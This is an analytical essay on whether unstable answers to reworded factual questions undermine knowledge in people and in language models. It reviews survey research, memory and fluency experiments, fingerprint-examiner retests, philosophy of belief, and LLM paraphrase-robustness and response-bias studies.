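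Real respondents don't divide so neatly. With k chosen to match the observed score on foreign aid, the model predicts that people would repeat about 37% of right answers, but they repeated 65%. Evidently many people had some information that favoured foreign aid but didn't settle the question. Graham similarly describes the wrong answers as "miseducated" guesses, based on whatever comes to mind when people read the question. Someone who guesses this way may feel quite sure one day, when the considerations they recall all point the same way, and give the opposite answer on another.

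Offering "don't know" as an option removes many of the guesses. Graham cites Luskin and Bullock (2011) and Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), who found that people who choose it tend to know little. He adds that those who do give an answer don't all firmly believe it. Saying "don't know" does not breach the safety condition, so forcing someone to choose can turn a harmless lapse into an error.

The wrong options matter too. In an earlier study of political knowledge, Graham found that about one respondent in ten was "very" or "absolutely" certain of a wrong answer, which he blamed on misleading options. One question offered Nancy Pelosi as the Senate minority leader, when the right answer was Chuck Schumer. Pelosi led the same party in the other chamber, so her name would have seemed familiar and nearly right.

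Open questions avoid this, but somebody has to decide which answers are good enough. James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira pointed out in 2009 that a major American election survey had marked people wrong for saying William Rehnquist was a Supreme Court judge, because they had not said he was the *chief* justice. These people would presumably have picked the right answer from a list. It would be odd to say that they knew who Rehnquist was in one format and not in the other, though a simple count of right and wrong answers would record a flip.

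### Errors from people who know better

Guessing can't explain every change from right to wrong. Psychologists have studied two kinds of error people make about facts they have in memory.

The first is the Moses illusion, which Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described in 1981. They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They do so even after being warned that some questions contain a mistake. People notice the error when the name fits the story badly, as Nixon does.

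It's less clear what the illusion shows about knowledge. The Moses question is not a fair rewording of the Noah question, because it contains a false claim and the best answer is to object to that claim. The person also gives the same answer, "two", to both versions, and it is correct about Noah. She fails to notice the wrong name, but she probably doesn't believe that Moses built the ark and would say "Noah" if asked whose it was. The illusion does show that people don't always use a fact they remember when a question calls for it.

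The second kind of error comes from repetition. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and rate how interesting each one is. Later they judge whether each statement on a new list is true, and some of those statements are repeated from the first list. They call the repeated ones true more often. The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to take in the second time, and that people treat this ease, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign of truth.

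Psychologists long assumed that this illusory truth effect was limited to claims people knew nothing about. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this with statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" and found the effect for these too. In this line of research, people who showed in a separate test that they knew what a cyclops was still rated the claim that the Minotaur is the one-eyed giant of Greek myth as more true if they had read it before.

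There are two ways this could come about, and the difference matters for the parity argument. A person might fail to retrieve the fact on that occasion and fall back on familiarity. Or familiarity might win even when she could have retrieved it. Fazio and colleagues wrote the two possibilities down as models with three probabilities. K is the chance that the person retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that she relies on fluency, and G the chance that she says "true" when she has to guess. The chance that she calls a *false* statement true is then:

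> Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
>
> Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

If K is 1, the first formula gives zero, however often she has heard the falsehood, and the second gives F. On the fluency-first model, even someone who can always retrieve a fact would sometimes accept its contrary because the contrary sounded familiar.

Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this because the original knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine and assumed that recognising a falsehood is as easy as recognising a truth. Once both problems were fixed, the two models fitted seven existing data sets about equally well.

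Two new experiments were meant to distinguish the knowledge-first model from the fluency-first model. In the first, 198 people judged 120 statements, half of which they had already seen. The statements were divided equally among truths, plausible falsehoods and glaring falsehoods. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers for all three, but least for the glaring falsehoods (a standardised effect of 0.17, against 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths). Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results well. In the second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg read a helpful or an irrelevant cue before each statement. The knowledge-first model again did much better, although strictly speaking it was also rejected.

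I think the knowledge-first model is currently more likely to be right, mostly because of the first experiment. Even on that model, K is rarely 1, so people sometimes fail to retrieve what they know and accept a familiar claim that contradicts it.

The effect of repetition nearly disappears for facts that nobody doubts. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that earlier exposure did not make "The Earth is a perfect square" seem more accurate. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, suspected that the usual true-or-false judgement was too coarse to detect a small shift. They showed 232 Americans eight highly implausible statements, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", five times each. The participants then rated these and eight new ones from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true).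 New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2.

The effect was 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and on average people still rated the statements as almost certainly false. The safety condition is about false beliefs, and being very slightly less sure that elephants are slower than cheetahs is not a false belief. Only 53% of the participants rated the repeated statements higher, while 28% rated them lower and 19% showed no difference. Lacassagne and colleagues take this as a sign that some people are more prone to the effect than others. They may be right, but ratings also vary by chance, so groups like these would appear even if everyone were equally prone.

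### Experts and their own earlier cases

Retests show how consistently experts answer questions they are trained to judge. Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and decide whether the prints come from the same finger, come from different fingers, or contain too little information to tell.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each, without telling them that they had judged the same pairs in a test about seven months before. The researchers knew which prints matched, so they could tell right decisions from wrong ones. They had made the test hard on purpose, for instance by choosing non-matching pairs that were difficult cases from searches of an FBI database covering 58 million people.

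The headline result is that examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions. What happened to the other 10% matters more here. These are the randomly chosen pairs on which the examiner's first decision was correct:

| Correct first decision | Total | Repeated | Changed to no conclusion | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 265 | 236 | 20 | 9 |
| Different fingers | 470 | 426 | 44 | 0 |

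Most of the changed decisions became "no conclusion," which involves no false belief. Only 9 of the 735 correct decisions, or 1.2%, turned into errors. In all nine, an examiner who had correctly matched two prints later said they came from different fingers. No examiner in this group changed a correct exclusion to a false match, the kind of mistake that could help convict an innocent person.

That is a good record, but a strict standard allows no errors. Each examiner judged each pair only twice. With ten attempts, examiners would probably have made at least one error on more of the pairs they had judged correctly.

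Wrong decisions were much less stable than right ones, as in Graham's surveys. The retest included 226 cases in which examiners had wrongly excluded a matching pair. They repeated the mistake in 68 (30%), found the match in 47, and reached no conclusion in most of the others. Four examiners were also retested on false matches they had made, one of them in a separate follow-up, and none repeated the error.

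The instability was concentrated in hard cases. Examiners repeated 92% of the matches they had rated easy or moderate, but 69% of those they had rated difficult. They had initially been unanimous on 257 of the 389 matching pairs in the random sample, and examiners later changed a decision about whether the prints matched for only two of those pairs. Time seems to have mattered little. When examiners saw the same crime-scene print twice within the first test, usually days apart, 92% of their judgements about whether it was clear enough to identify someone stayed the same, compared with 90% after seven months.

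Ulery and colleagues attribute most of this to borderline cases. Print quality varies continuously, but the examiner has to choose one of a few categories, so a small difference in how she sees a smudged ridge can change her decision. Something similar may happen when a survey respondent with a vague idea of the federal budget has to pick one of four options.

### Facts that people have known for years

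There is therefore plenty of evidence that people often change their answers about half-remembered or contested facts. There is much less evidence about facts they have known for years and use often, such as their own name or their country's capital.

Some of Graham's science questions come fairly close. He asked whether the continents move and whether average global temperatures are higher than they were 100 years ago. People who answered these two correctly hardly wavered in the second round. Those who answered them wrongly lost more than 0.3 of their belief, and on average came to think the right answer was more likely than not. This suggests many of the wrong answers were guesses or slips. The statements about elephants and a square Earth fit this pattern, since repeating the opposite of a well-known fact five times barely changes people's belief in it.

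No one in Graham's panels was asked for their own name or their country's capital. Survey researchers have little reason to ask questions that nearly everyone gets right, because the answers reveal little about how people differ. Few people would probably get their own name wrong if asked again, and the upper limit of 4% for confident answers about politics supports this expectation. But that limit comes from facts that people learn from the news and could forget.

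These studies also leave the parity argument's claim about rewordings largely untested. Graham asked his questions in the same words each time, the repetition experiments changed what people had read beforehand, and the fingerprint examiners saw the same images twice. A direct test would ask the same people one factual question in many checked wordings and repeat one wording exactly for comparison. Even if such a test found no errors in 300 independent answers about people's own addresses, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, and a strict standard requires it to be zero.

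## Does a changed answer mean a changed belief?

The parity argument assumes that a person who gives a different answer has a different belief. It needs this assumption because the safety condition applies to beliefs, and surveys record only what people say. But someone who answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another may have misheard, guessed or clicked the wrong button, in which case she never believed that Sydney was Australia's capital.

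Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about why people change their answers, mostly using questions about policy. Their explanations also apply fairly well to factual questions, but differ on whether anything in the person's mind has changed.

### People with no opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews that put the same policy questions to the same Americans about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Their party loyalties were far steadier than their views on any policy.

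People's first answers predicted their answers in the third interview as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted better. Converse instead proposed a "black and white" model, in which a hard core of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. The guessing model for factual questions divides people in the same way. If s is the share of people in the hard core and the question has two sides, the share who change their answer is (1 − s)/2.

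If seven people in 20 switch sides, s is 0.3, so about 70% of the public would have no opinion on a typical issue. That figure is rough because only one question fitted the model almost perfectly. It asked whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, and its hard core was under 20% of the electorate. For the other questions, Converse allowed for a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

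On this model, even steady answers can be due to chance. If the hard core is 20% of people, a quarter of the other 80% will still pick the same side three times in a row. So 40% of people will look perfectly consistent, and half of them will have been guessing.

When someone with no opinion changes her answer, her belief hasn't changed, because she had none on either occasion. The same is true of someone who guesses at a factual question. Her wrong guess doesn't breach the safety condition, since she doesn't believe it, but her right answer wasn't knowledge either, because it was also a guess.

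### Vague questions

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) modeled people as having attitudes that they must express through vague questions and answer categories. He estimated how much error this vagueness causes, applied the estimate to the main earlier study, and concluded that vagueness explained nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers.

A steady attitude seen through noise also produces the odd result from the third interview. Write a person's answer on occasion t as her fixed attitude a plus a fresh random error e:

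> answer at t = a + e(t)

If the errors are independent and equally large each time, the correlation between any two interviews is

> Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The time between interviews does not appear in the formula, so the first interview predicts the third as well as the second does. That result therefore can't tell us whether most people have no opinion or whether they have one that the questions measure badly.

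Converse had already answered the complaint that bad questions were to blame for unstable answers. He found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much steadier answers to the standard question on it, approaching the steadiness of party loyalty. If the wording were the whole problem, their answers should have been unsteady too. This is a good reply, though people who care about an issue may also be better at working out what a vague question means.

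If Achen is right, a changed answer comes from misreading the question or from options that fit a steady opinion poorly. With a factual question, for example, someone might skim "Which Australian city is the national capital?", think it asks for the largest city, and answer "Sydney", which correctly answers the question she thought she was reading.

### Whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected an assumption behind both accounts, that a person who has an attitude on an issue normally has only one. They began with a 1980 panel in which only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer when asked six months apart about relations with Russia or the level of government services. About 30% would have done so by chance, because these questions had more than two possible answers.

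They proposed that most people hold reasons, or "considerations", on both sides of most issues, and that people answer by averaging the considerations in their mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, although recent thoughts are more likely to. In one interview, for example, a teacher strongly favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education.

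A person's answer can change without any change in their views. Suppose 70% of a woman's considerations favour more spending. Each time someone asks, she recalls a few at random and goes with the majority, so her answer can differ from one time to the next.

| Considerations recalled | Chance she favours more spending | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% |
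| 5 | 84% | 27% |

Her considerations are the same in every row, but she gives steadier answers when she recalls more of them. On this account, careful thought should make people change their answers less often, even if they learn nothing new.

To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. Half answered each policy question and then described what had just gone through their minds, while the other half talked through the question's main phrases before answering. About 75% of those who talked first showed some sign of conflicting views, compared with 36% to 48% of the others. The reasons people gave tended to match their answers, with correlations averaging about 0.7 when the reasons came after the answer and 0.4 when they came first.

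People who have just given an answer may produce reasons that suit it, which could explain some of the stronger correlation. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to errors in recording the answers, and they accept that the correlations don't prove that the reasons caused the answers. There were also few changed answers to explain. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an earlier paper on the same survey, Zaller and Feldman (1987) note that answers to the survey's three policy questions were unusually stable.

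The earlier paper argues that people often interpret a question so differently in two interviews that they are effectively answering different questions. If so, the teacher's changed answer resembles a misreading. But the teacher may have understood the question both times and reached opposite conclusions from different reasons. If those conclusions were beliefs, this explanation undermines claims of knowledge more than any other. People who answered Graham's budget question correctly from whatever came to mind may not have known the answer, since they could easily have remembered something else and believed a falsehood.

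### Four steps, and some randomness

In 1988, Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski divided answering a question into four steps, a scheme they developed with Lance Rips in a 2000 book. A person has to understand the question (comprehension), recall relevant memories (retrieval), combine them into a view (judgement) and fit that view to the available answers (response). An interview can affect every step. An earlier question about birth defects might change how a person understands a later question about abortion, or which reasons come to mind.

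This scheme mostly complements the other accounts by showing where in the answering process their causes operate. Vague wording disturbs comprehension and response. During retrieval, chance affects which considerations come to mind, and this changes the judgement. A person with no opinion has little to retrieve. Because the scheme can accommodate almost any order or wording effect, it doesn't predict which ones will occur.

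Jenke and King's working paper *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026) tests the older accounts more directly by asking the same people identical questions twice within one survey, with similar questions in between. In most of the questions, respondents chose between two candidates described by a list of attributes. The 23% rate of response instability that PPC Land reported is the average across 53 of these surveys. Memory doesn't seem to have interfered, since none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with the same design mentioned seeing a repeated question.

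Jenke and King compared four questions from a major American election survey with improved versions, and none of the improvements significantly changed the flip rate. Asking the same lead-in question first both times didn't help either, which they take as evidence against Zaller and Feldman's theory. That test is weaker than it looks, because the theory says considerations come to mind partly by chance, and an identical lead-in wouldn't remove the chance.

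Jenke and King then tried to hold people's beliefs fixed. In one experiment, respondents read only that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country, then voted for four separate offices. Always choosing A gave the best chance of being right, but 45% of respondents didn't do so. The average across eight such experiments was about 50%. Jenke and King conclude that much instability comes from randomness in people themselves, which no survey could remove entirely. Some respondents may have split their votes on purpose to hedge, but their answers still differed while the information behind them stayed the same.

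If a person chooses one of two options with probability p each time, the chance that two answers differ is 2p(1 − p). If everyone picks the option they favour 87% of the time, about 23% of people will change their answer even if nobody's belief has changed. Converse's model produces the same 23% if 54% of people always give the same answer and the other 46% choose at random. The flip rate alone is therefore not enough to tell which of these populations gave the answers.

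Some of the randomness comes from inattention. Respondents who spent about two seconds choosing between candidates flipped roughly half the time, as they would if choosing at random, while the rate levelled off at 22% among those who took ten seconds or more. People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey flipped 13 percentage points more often than those who had not been preoccupied at all. Jenke and King also found that answers to harder questions were less stable. A long question about environmental regulation, with a seven-point scale, had a flip rate of 53%, though seven options also leave more room for small changes. Almost nobody changed their answer when asked their gender, which is only one question but the closest of them to ordinary knowledge.

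### Partial and divided beliefs

All these accounts treat a person as either having a belief or not. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), thinks this is often too simple. On his view, believing something means tending to act, think and feel as a typical believer would. A man who believes there is beer in his fridge tends to say so, to look there when he wants one, and to be surprised if the beer has gone. Someone with all these tendencies has the belief and someone with none lacks it, but a person with only some may be in between, so that it's not quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't.

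This allows a third description of the woman who gives both "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital, in which her belief depends on what else she would do. If she would look for the parliament in Canberra and be surprised to hear a newsreader place it in Sydney, her one answer of "Sydney" hardly matters. If her other reactions are just as mixed, she is somewhere between believing that the capital is Canberra and not believing it. Critics have replied that ordinary degrees of confidence can describe such people well enough.

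Schwitzgebel also discusses what can excuse a failure to act on a belief. The man with the beer may deny having any because he is stingy, because he doesn't understand the guest's language, or because a gunman has told him to keep quiet. None of these reasons suggests that he lacks the belief. Schwitzgebel considers distraction a weaker excuse. He judges an excuse by whether the failure is limited to a narrow set of circumstances or suggests that the person would fall short in many others. He doubts that any explicit rule can capture this and relies on practised judgement. That may work for people, whom we have watched all our lives, but nobody has comparable practice with language models.

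A sincere answer may also differ from a person's settled belief. In a draft of *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) describes people who sincerely declare that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they were not. Counting only settled beliefs toward safety might exclude "Sydney" as a passing judgement, but it would also exclude the judgement the woman with the stopped clock would have made ten minutes earlier, so that mistake would no longer count against her knowing the time.

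A person may also have a belief available for some questions and not for others. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give the example of someone who cannot think of an English word ending in "mt" but agrees at once that "dreamt" is one. Converse describes something similar in politics, where many Americans supported general principles of freedom and tolerance but rejected their application to particular cases. He thought they honestly held both opinions and had never connected them. *Believe It or Not*, a 2016 paper on people whose behaviour conflicts with what they say, lists three possible responses: giving up the idea of a unified mind, questioning the person's rationality, or accepting more kinds of belief-like states.

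If the woman's mind is divided in this way, one part might believe the capital is Canberra because she learned it at school, while another believes it is Sydney because she has seen its opera house on television for years. She then has both a true belief and a false one, and whether the false one makes the true one unsafe again depends on how broadly one defines the basis of a belief. Someone who assumes a new division for every wrong answer could defend any claim to knowledge.

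### The hesitant examinee

Colin Radford argued in 1966 that a person can know something without being sure of it, and perhaps without believing it. *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer 2012) discusses a version of his example in which a student called Kate has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. Just as she reaches the question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", the correct year, feeling that she is guessing. Many people want to say that she knew the date all along.

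Rose and Schaffer hold that knowledge requires standing belief, the kind a person can have without bringing it to mind. On that view, Kate still has her belief when she panics, even though she can't recall it. Schwitzgebel argues that knowledge does not require belief.

Suppose Kate's panic could easily have led her to write "1605". If every wrong answer counted against safety, she would not have known the date. Anyone who thinks she did know it has to say that an error made in panic and without confidence does not count against safety. The safety condition as stated allows this, because Kate would not have believed what she wrote. The error would be harder to excuse if she had written "1605" with complete confidence.

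Anyone who thinks Kate knows the date also needs to explain why her stored memory counts as knowledge when other stored information does not. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational*, point out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. One reply is that Kate can normally recall the date and use it, and the panic only briefly prevents her from doing so.

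### Which flips count

A changed answer is not always evidence against knowledge. A workable rule is that a wrong answer to a fair rewording counts against knowledge only if the respondent understood the question, accepted the answer as true, and reached it on the same basis as the right answer. Applying this rule requires evidence about what caused the error.

| What went wrong | Is there a false belief about the question? | What would point to this cause |
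|---|---|---|
| She had no belief and guessed both times | No, but she did not know the answer anyway | Her answers vary even when the wording stays the same |
| She misread the question | No | She gives the wrong meaning when she explains it in her own words |
| She could not recall the fact and guessed | No | She says she is unsure, and a hint brings the fact back |
| She recalled something false and accepted it | Yes | She is confident and makes the same mistake when she meets that wording again |
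| She drew on different considerations each time | Yes, if she accepted both conclusions | Her reasons change along with her answer |
| She chose the wrong option by accident | No | She corrects it as soon as she sees it |

These signs are fallible because people are often poor judges of why they gave an answer, and a confident person may refuse to correct a slip. The clearest evidence probably comes from repeating each wording several times, since a false belief prompted by a particular wording should recur when that wording is repeated, while a slip rarely should.

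The rule also needs a default for errors whose cause nobody knows, which will be most of them. Excusing these errors would let almost any respondent keep a claim to knowledge, since somebody can always suggest a misreading, but counting them would deny knowledge to some people who marked the wrong answer by accident. Either default could be defensible, but a researcher who excuses unexplained errors in people and counts them in models has assumed the difference that the comparison was meant to test. Researchers therefore need to set the rule and its default before anyone looks at a model's answers.

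It is unclear whether models have beliefs at all. Hofweber and colleagues assume that a model's internal states represent the world and ask whether those states could be beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective if they predict text badly. They conclude that such a model may have no beliefs, but that further training which rewards truthful answers can give it some. If a model has no beliefs, it lacks knowledge for that reason, and not because its changing answers make its beliefs unsafe.

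Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a model's beliefs, if it has any, from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This would distinguish answers that change through random selection from answers that change because the belief has changed. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20%, and the software picks between them at random using those probabilities. It will print "Sydney" about one time in five, although the strength of the belief stays the same. If a new wording lowers "Canberra" to 30%, the belief itself has changed. A belief held at 80% may be too weak to count as knowledge, but the occasional "Sydney" is no further reason to doubt that it does. Anyone who excuses the random "Sydney" for this reason should also excuse a person whose answers vary while her beliefs stay the same, as Jenke and King think often happens.

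## How do people and models compare on reworded questions?

Researchers have put far more reworded questions to language models than to people. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, and it has no memory of earlier wordings if each one starts a new conversation. Few studies give the same questions to both, so most of the evidence on models lacks a human comparison.

### Models on factual questions

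Faghih and colleagues had 13 models always choose the most probable next word, with no randomness. The same question should then get the same answer every time, so any change must come from the wording. They used four sets of questions. SimpleQA covers short, often obscure facts, TruthfulQA covers topics on which many people hold false beliefs, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems. Some rewordings changed the sentence structure and others the tone, for instance by making a question more formal or casual.

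Average scores hide changes that cancel out, as the survey totals on foreign aid did. A model's accuracy across all the wordings was typically within five points of its accuracy on the originals, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original questions right. When Faghih and colleagues replaced the verdict on each original answer with the verdict that most wordings received, about 4.3% of all the questions went from right to not right and about 4.4% went the other way, so the score changed by only 0.1 points.

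The share of questions that a model gets right in *any* wording and the share it gets right in *every* wording are much further apart:

| Model on SimpleQA | Right in the original wording | Right in any wording | Right in every wording | Right answers that survived every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 22.5% | 8.4% | 54% |
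| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 38% |

The last column divides the fourth by the second. Declining to answer counts as a failure here, so a right answer that did not survive rewording may have become a refusal rather than a wrong answer. Rewording lowered GPT-4o's share of right answers from 19.8% to 17.4% and its share of wrong answers from 24.4% to 19.1%, while the share of questions it declined rose from 55.8% to 63.6%. Many of its lost right answers therefore probably became refusals.

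The headline figure of 47% has the same weakness. Three small models reached it, each on a different set of questions. The one that did so on SimpleQA, Qwen 3 1.7B, got about 1% of the original questions right and hardly any more in other wordings, so at least 44 of its 47 percentage points must come from questions that it answered wrongly in one wording and declined in another.

The mathematical problems have no such category, so conflicting answers always include a wrong one. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the original GSM8K problems and an average of 89.7% across wordings. The share it solved in every wording is less certain, because Faghih and colleagues give 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. Their figures for factual questions don't have this discrepancy.

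Larger models flipped less often. Letting a model reason at length before answering also reduced flips on average, but not on obscure facts. For Qwen 3 32B on TruthfulQA, reasoning cut the share of questions where the original verdict differed from the majority verdict from 13.7% to 9.5%. On SimpleQA, it raised that share from 15.0% to 20.5%. Perhaps reasoning helps a model reject a popular misconception but doesn't help it recall a date it barely learned.

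GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 models came out in the spring of 2025 and are well behind the strongest models of October 2026. If the trend with size and accuracy has continued, current models flip less than these did, but it would be surprising if they never flipped. Even the most accurate model on TruthfulQA, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, got 81.8% of the original questions right but only 69.8% right in every wording.

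Faghih and colleagues argue that a model that answers an open question correctly in at least one wording probably has the knowledge, because a correct guess is so unlikely. Someone guessing the capital of France, for example, would have thousands of cities to choose from. This argument is reasonable for questions with many possible answers, but weaker when a little information narrows the options, as it does for someone torn between Canberra and Sydney.

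They also tried to recover this hidden knowledge by having models write their own paraphrases before answering. Six of the seven models got more SimpleQA questions right, but the gains were small and some had drawbacks. GPT-3.5 declined far fewer questions, and its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. The increase in wrong answers makes it a worse respondent by the safety condition.

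A larger study of multiple-choice tests found a similar effect. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model write five rewordings of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six popular tests. The scores of 34 models fell significantly on the rewordings, although the models' ranking changed little.

One explanation is that models partly memorised the original questions during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because models also answer some questions correctly only after rewording. GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least one rewording of 20.4% of the SimpleQA questions it had missed in their original wording.

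A low flip rate isn't always a sign of knowledge either. Four of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested had identical scores on each of the six tests, all between 22% and 27%. A model that always picked the same option number out of four would get scores like these and never flip, without knowing any of the answers.

### How much comes from the scoring?

Some apparent flips happen because the scoring program misreads the answer. For example, a model might reply "B" to one instruction and write out the text of option B for another. A program that looks for a single letter will mark the longer reply wrong.

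Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions under 12 differently worded instructions and scored the answers in two ways. The first was a common automatic method that compares the probabilities of the answer options. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from evaluation methods rather than the models.

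The paper is probably right about average scores, but its own data show more variation in individual answers. People marked a model's answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all 12 instructions. The verdict was the same under every instruction for 73% of the questions, and it changed for the rest even though people did the marking. The share with the same verdict throughout was 88% on SimpleQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

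The 88% is for GPT-4.1-mini, which Faghih and colleagues also tested on SimpleQA. They found that its verdict was the same in every wording for 82% of questions. The two figures are close, considering how the tests differed. Hua and colleagues reworded only the instructions and had just 50 questions, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and counted declining to answer as a separate verdict.

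Even a good judge creates some false flips. If a judge misreads 1% of answers at random and a question has nine wordings, at least one verdict will be wrong about 9% of the time. Faghih and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting a verdict on a factual question only when at least three of four judges agreed. Lunardi and colleagues took a model's most probable next word as its answer, and Hua and colleagues criticise a similar automatic method. But Lunardi and colleagues kept the answer format and the order of the options fixed while changing the question, so poor scoring is less likely to explain their results.

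### Survey wordings that shift people

Survey research offers another way to compare people and models, because its experiments show which wording changes shift people's answers and in which direction. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered questions from a Pew Research Center panel in five ways that earlier experiments had found to shift people's answers, including reversing the options, inviting agreement and replacing "allow" with "forbid". They also introduced three kinds of spelling mistake that earlier research had found harmless for people. The most severe scrambled the middle of each word, as in "Do you thnik that pvarite citziens sluhod be aewolld to piolt derons".

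None of the nine models shifted in the human direction on all five kinds of change, and all nine shifted significantly in response to some of the spelling mistakes. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 came closest to people, but spelling mistakes still changed its answers on three of the five sets of questions. Llama 2's chat versions, which were trained further on people's ratings of answers, reacted less than the basic versions to the changes that move people and more to the spelling mistakes. Overall, the models were too sensitive to some changes and less sensitive than people to others.

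These models are now old, and the study did not test the altered questions on people. Tjuatja and colleagues assumed that the effects found in earlier experiments would carry over to the new questions. Some of the alterations were also not fair rewordings. One version of a question asked whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit, and the other asked whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid, so a person could consistently say no to both.

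Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree. The models classified legal texts, for example by deciding whether a contract clause was valid or void. Braun put each question in a neutral form that named both options, as a yes-or-no question ("Is this clause valid?"), as a request to agree and as a request to disagree. A consistent model would choose the first option (here, "valid") equally often in every form. A model with the human tendency would choose it more often in the yes-or-no and "agree" forms, and less often in the "disagree" form.

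These are the results for the English texts, recalculated from Braun's counts of about 3,400 answers per model and form:

| Model | Neutral | Yes or no | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

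All five models chose the first option less often in every other form than in the neutral one, so the yes-or-no and "agree" forms moved them in the opposite direction to people. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing.

That conclusion doesn't fit the "disagree" form well. There, "no" means choosing the first option, so a lean towards "no" should have raised the figures in the last column, but they fell. Braun reports a rise in "no" answers because he compares them with how often a model chose the second option in the neutral form. Alternatively, the neutral form may have drawn the models towards the first option by naming it first. Some of the shift would then be an order effect, which people show too. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

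Whatever the cause, the shifts are large. GPT-4o's share went from 63% to 37% between the neutral and yes-or-no forms, so at least 26% of its answers changed. The classifications have right answers, which makes this better evidence about knowledge than most survey experiments. The models generated their words by random sampling in this study, but randomness alone would not shift thousands of answers in the same direction.

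Models also respond to features of a question that people barely notice. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. The models leaned towards whichever answer was labelled "A", even when it was not at the top of the list. People also tend to prefer the first option in a printed list, but because of its position, not its letter. When the researchers averaged the answers over different orders, the base models' preferences were nearly equal across options. Models have no true answers to these questions, which covered topics like health insurance and recent childbirth, so the study shows a bias in how models choose options but doesn't test what they know.

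Earlier text can shift a model's factual answers, much as earlier questions shift people's opinions. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models whether true statements, such as that the city of Surat is in India, were true. They then asked again after inserting 100 statements about things that do not exist, such as a city called Norminsk. In the worst case, the model stopped accepting 36.3% of the true statements it had previously accepted. Statements from well-known fiction had a smaller effect.

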